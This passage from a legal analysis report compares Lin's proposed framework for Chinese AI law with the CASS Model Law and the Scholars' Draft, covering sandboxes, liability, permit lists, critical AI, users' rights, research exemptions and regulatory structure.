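Sandboxes also leave open who pays when a trial injures someone. Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *The Functions, Limits and Lessons of the EU's AI Regulatory Sandbox System*, criticises the AI Act for giving participants no grounds for reduced liability in tort. The Act protects companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith from administrative fines, but they remain liable to people they harm. Under Xu's proposal, a company testing whether a technique works would not be liable for unexpected technical deviations if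 it followed its filed plan. In tests of real applications, the exemption would cover only slight harm caused by the technology's inherent limits, and never intentional harm or gross negligence. The company would also have to file a risk assessment, carry out its safeguards and report regularly.

If Xu's exemption extends to private claims, the injured person bears the loss, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's new rights. A patient would have a right against a hospital that uses AI normally but perhaps not against one that uses the same system in a trial. The EU's division seems better for this reason, though it may deter small firms. Compulsory insurance for participants could ease much of that concern without taking away anyone's claim.

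### One model in a hospital and a hiring office

A hypothetical example, not Lin's own, shows how the law's two parts would work together. A start-up trains a language model, which a hospital later uses to suggest diagnoses and a retailer uses to rank job applicants.

The science and technology part of the law would apply during training. The start-up would choose its own methods, put the project through an ethics review and might benefit from an exception for copyrighted text. It would still need a lawful basis for using any patient records in the data, because freedom of research does not exempt it from data protection rules.

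The start-up then opens the model to the public as a chatbot. Under the existing measures on generative AI, a service that can sway public opinion needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. According to Wang Yi's account, Lin would move the filing to after release. If the start-up instead gave the model away as open source, Han would exempt it from the AI law altogether, and most of the responsibility would shift to the hospital and the retailer.

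Once a hospital uses AI, the application part governs that use, alongside medical law. Software that advises on a diagnosis generally needs approval as a medical device, and a doctor remains responsible for the decision. Patients might gain a new right to know that AI was involved and to ask the doctor to reconsider. Xu would allow medical AI to depart from established treatment standards in a closely monitored trial, and would add the new treatment to the standards if it proved effective and its risks were manageable.

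Official programmes now tend to offer help more than exemptions. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), the industry ministry and the drug regulator give selected developers of AI medical devices regulatory and technical support. Xu cites figures showing that a model developed with Beijing Children's Hospital diagnosed 82% of test cases correctly, against an average of 78% for attending physicians. In such a trial, a hospital would need to know which children the model misdiagnosed as well as its average score, because a model can do better overall and still miss a rare disease that a doctor would catch.

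The retailer needs no device approval, although the model is the same. Discrimination law and article 24 apply, and a new right might entitle applicants to reasons and to review by a person. A sandbox is harder to run fairly here because many applicants would fear losing the job if they refused to take part, even though Xu requires that they be able to refuse. The retailer could avoid this by letting recruiters decide as usual while the software scores the same applications in the background. The regulator could then compare the two sets of results before anyone relied on the software.

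The line between research and use blurs once the start-up improves the model with corrections from the hospital's doctors. It makes more sense to classify each act separately, with retraining the model as development and giving doctors the new version as use. Treating the whole arrangement as research would put patients outside the application rules, and treating it all as use would burden every experiment. Under separate classification, the hospital would have to check each important update before relying on it.

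Even so, the hospital could discover a fault that also affects the retailer, such as a tendency to misread dates. Ding's approach gives the hospital little reason to tell anyone else. Under Lin's scheme, lawmakers could add duties for the hospital to report such faults to the start-up and for the start-up to warn its other customers.

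## How Lin's design compares with the two scholars' drafts

The Model Law, one of the two scholars' drafts, already requires such warnings. Under its Article 34, a company whose AI service suffers a security incident must tell the model's developer, who must investigate at once. If the fault arose during development, the developer must suspend the product until the problem is gone and alert the other companies whose services use the model. A hospital that only uses the software has no such duty, although Article 33 encourages outsiders to report weaknesses.

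A CASS research group led by Zhou Hui published version 1.0 of the Model Law in August 2023. Article numbers here follow DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The Scholars' Draft came out on 16 March 2024, and its text is in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' (2024) *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Its seven drafters include Cheng Ying and Han Xuzhi, and it contains Cheng's exception for training data and Han's exemption for pure research.

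Neither draft is an official bill. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's forum on the Model Law, writes that such drafts sometimes contribute directly to legislation and sometimes have little effect. Zhou Hanhua, who now criticizes the idea of a single AI statute, helped draft a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

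Lin's abstract mentions neither draft, so the comparisons below are this report's own. His article appeared after both drafts, but he may not have written it in response to them.

### The Model Law's list of permits

The Model Law's main tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services. Under Article 24, a company must obtain a permit before it researches, develops or provides anything on the list. The applicant must be a Chinese legal person headed by a Chinese citizen, and must have specialist safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan (Article 25). A new National AI Office would issue the permits. It would have 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days to decide on a complete application, with one possible extension of 10 days.

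Providers of anything not on the list only have to file basic information and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days after launch (Article 44). According to Wang Yi, Lin also wants filing to follow release.

The draft lets the Office decide what goes on the list. Article 23 directs the Office to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or used it illegally. These criteria suit a system that controls a power grid, but they suit hiring software less well because such software can treat applicants unfairly while working as its owner intended.

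Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, have extra duties under Article 43 whether or not they are on the list. They must set rules for the companies that use their models, cut off those that seriously break the law, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. This goes further than China's trial rules on ethics committees, because a company's own staff could not dominate the body.

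The CASS group has revised the text several times. Version 1.1 followed within weeks, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), published in April 2024, kept the negative list and added rules on open source and intellectual property. Zhou Hui explained in the Beihang symposium that providers off the list would have to file only once they had a certain number of users, and that people who offer AI free and as open source could have their liability reduced. The liability provision addressed Qiheng Chen's complaint in the DigiChina forum that version 1.0 treated open models like any others.

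Version 3.0 came out in June 2025, about eight months after Lin's article. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues summarize the draft. They list a "safe harbor" limiting liability for generative AI, tax incentives for small firms, protection for whistleblowers and rights for end users, and they call the draft an "experimentalist shift" towards comprehensive rules. The word "experimentalist" is close to Lin's, but the draft keeps the permit system.

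### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft singles out "critical AI" and has no general permit list. Article 50 defines critical AI as AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Other laws could add to these categories.

Providers must register within seven working days of learning that officials have classified their AI as critical. Developers and providers of critical AI must also appoint a named person responsible for safety, assess the risks at least once a year, tell users about any risks they find and prepare an emergency plan (Articles 52 to 56). Other developers and providers have lighter duties, including a risk assessment before release. Zhang Linghan argued in the symposium that this division would greatly reduce the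 burden on ordinary developers.

A whole chapter covers the rights of users and other people affected by AI, including equal treatment, information about a system's limits and risks, privacy, and a right to sue when a provider refuses a request. Under Article 35, anyone whose interests an AI product may significantly affect can ask for an explanation, reject a decision made only by AI, and have it made again with a person involved. Article 37 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers on the basis of AI alone.

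Another chapter sets rules for particular settings. In courts, government offices and medicine, for example, people may use AI's decisions only as a reference. This is more detail than one would expect from Zhang's 2024 article, which calls for a statute of general provisions.

Liability depends partly on the category. If ordinary AI causes harm, the provider is liable if it breached its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault (Article 85). The rule for critical AI would help a misdiagnosed patient who cannot see inside the system, but it also ties tort liability to a regulatory tier, which Xu Rongling warns against. The Model Law presumes fault for all AI, but only where the developer or provider has breached a duty under the law (Article 66).

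| | Lin | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Not the natural basis for the law | Permits for listed AI, filing for the rest | Extra duties for critical AI |
| Rights | Broad new rights, none named | Explanations for users | Explanation, refusal and human review for people affected |
| Research | Autonomy, built-in ethics, fewer barriers | State support, but permits for listed research | State support and a research exemption |
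| Regulator | None named | National AI Office | Existing departments with a coordinating body |
| Revision | Trials and authorising legislation | Updates to the list, sandbox | Adjustable grades, pilots |

### Risk tiers and people who are not users

Both drafts rely on risk management more than Lin would like, but neither relies on it alone. Zhao Jingwu, one of the drafters of the Scholars' Draft, rejects a single theory of AI law much as Lin does. That draft also has separate chapters on promotion, rights and special settings, which cover much of what Lin wants from his two roles. Lin's criticism therefore applies more fully to the Model Law, where what matters most about any product is whether it is on the list.

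Lin's objection to classification applies to both drafts. Suppose the start-up's chatbot is not on the Model Law's list when a retailer begins using it to rank job applicants. Article 29 requires a permit holder to apply again if a new use changes the risk, but this would not cover the start-up, which has no permit, or the retailer, which is only a user. Under the Scholars' Draft, officials would have to decide whether hiring affects "dignity" enough to be critical. If they decided it did not, the applicant would not benefit from the reversed burden of proof.

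The rights in the two drafts also have gaps. Article 36 of the Model Law lets "AI users" demand an explanation, but it defines users as those who make use of AI, which here means the retailer rather than the applicant it rejected. The Scholars' Draft does protect the applicant, but it directs her request to the "AI provider", probably the software company, which may be able to explain the ranking but cannot reconsider her for the job. Article 37 does not clearly help either, because she never became the retailer's worker. The existing right in the Personal Information Protection Law suits her case better, since it applies to the organisation that decides how to process her data.

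Lin's approach could close this gap because he traces the problem to the setting in which people use AI, and a right designed for that setting would naturally bind the retailer or the hospital. But Lin does not say in his abstract whom his new rights would bind, while the Scholars' Draft, despite its gaps, contains wording that a court could apply.

### How free research would be

Version 1.0 of the Model Law conflicts most with Lin's design in its treatment of research. Its permits cover research as well as products, so officials could stop a listed project before it began, whereas Lin wants the law to respect scientific autonomy. The permit also requires the head of the organisation to be a Chinese citizen, which has little to do with whether an experiment is safe. However, one advantage of the permit over a general promise of autonomy is that it lets someone outside the laboratory examine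 a dangerous experiment in advance.

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft goes to the other extreme and excludes scientific research from the law altogether. Read literally, this would also exclude research from the articles that provide for its public funding, which the drafters can hardly have intended. The exclusion would also leave ethics in pure research to other rules, while Lin wants the AI law itself to help make ethics part of research. Exempting research from particular duties would fit his aims better.

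The same article exempts free and open-source AI. Han justified this in the symposium by saying that developers can't effectively control what others do with an open model. That is a good reason not to make them answer for every later use, but they can still test the model before releasing it. As written, the exemption would let a company train a foundation model large enough to count as critical, release it as free, open-source AI and avoid the duties attached to critical AI.

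On training data, Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft adopts Cheng's exception for copyrighted works almost unchanged, but would require developers to mark the source of the data conspicuously. The draft does not explain how to do this for a model trained on millions of works. Zhou Hui says an AI law could combine free use with statutory licences, under which a developer needs no permission but normally has to pay. Lin's call to remove barriers is compatible with both free use and statutory licences, although an illustrator would much prefer a statutory licence.

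### One regulator or several

Zhou Hui defends the Model Law by arguing that if the boundaries between risk tiers are unclear, companies cannot plan and their compliance costs rise, whereas with a list they know which activities need approval. Wang Jun, another drafter, made a similar point when the first version came out, saying that clear obligations improve the business environment.

A published list would be easier for a small company to follow than a broad right whose meaning courts have yet to settle. The Office would have to publish the first list six months before the law took effect, but Article 73 requires it only to publish later changes promptly, so a company could finish a product and then find it on the list. A permit also might not protect the company from claims for compensation.

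The Model Law's drafters also want to prevent what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), in which several agencies claim authority over the same matter. Companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work suggest that the problem is real, but it is less clear whether a new office would solve it. Mingli Shi pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the Personal Information Protection Law gave the internet regulator a coordinating role, yet privacy supervision remained split among several bodies. Shi thinks an AI office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and that lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing agencies so that the office doesn't become one more agency with overlapping authority.

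The Scholars' Draft avoids that dispute by leaving supervision to existing departments, each in its own field, with a national mechanism to coordinate them (Articles 58 to 60). Cheng defends leaving room for later institutional reform, and notes that general-purpose models are used in too many fields to fit easily within one regulator's remit. Medical regulators would judge medical AI, which suits Lin's emphasis on settings, but a company selling one model to hospitals and banks might still deal with several authorities.

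Lin does not name a regulator in his abstract. The rights he proposes would let people go to court whichever agency was in charge, but his experiments need a body to admit companies, collect the results and change the rules. If each department ran its own trials, someone would still have to compare them. The coordination mechanism in the Scholars' Draft could do that, and so could the Model Law's office, provided it did not treat every trial as another permit application.

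### What happens after a trial

Lin's experimentalism is less distinctive than it first appears, because both drafts also provide for changes to their rules. The Model Law directs the Office to update the negative list regularly, and the Scholars' Draft directs departments to adjust the grades as technology, industries and uses develop (Article 61). Both also provide for supervised trials, in which participating companies may receive relief from liability. In the symposium, Zhang says the aim is regulation that can be revised repeatedly.

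Under the authorising legislation that Lin favours, the legislature must decide what to do with a rule once the authorised trial period ends. Neither version 1.0 of the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft requires officials to evaluate a trial, publish the results or reconsider a rule because of them.

Later versions of the Model Law move closer to this. Zhou Hui proposes special AI zones, where cities would have more freedom in governing AI, and version 3.0 would require officials to assess whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang sees merit in changing rules without a general statute, writing that China's approach stands out for quick, targeted responses to concrete problems. Departmental rules allow such speed, but a trial that needs an exemption from a statute would still have to go through the legislature.
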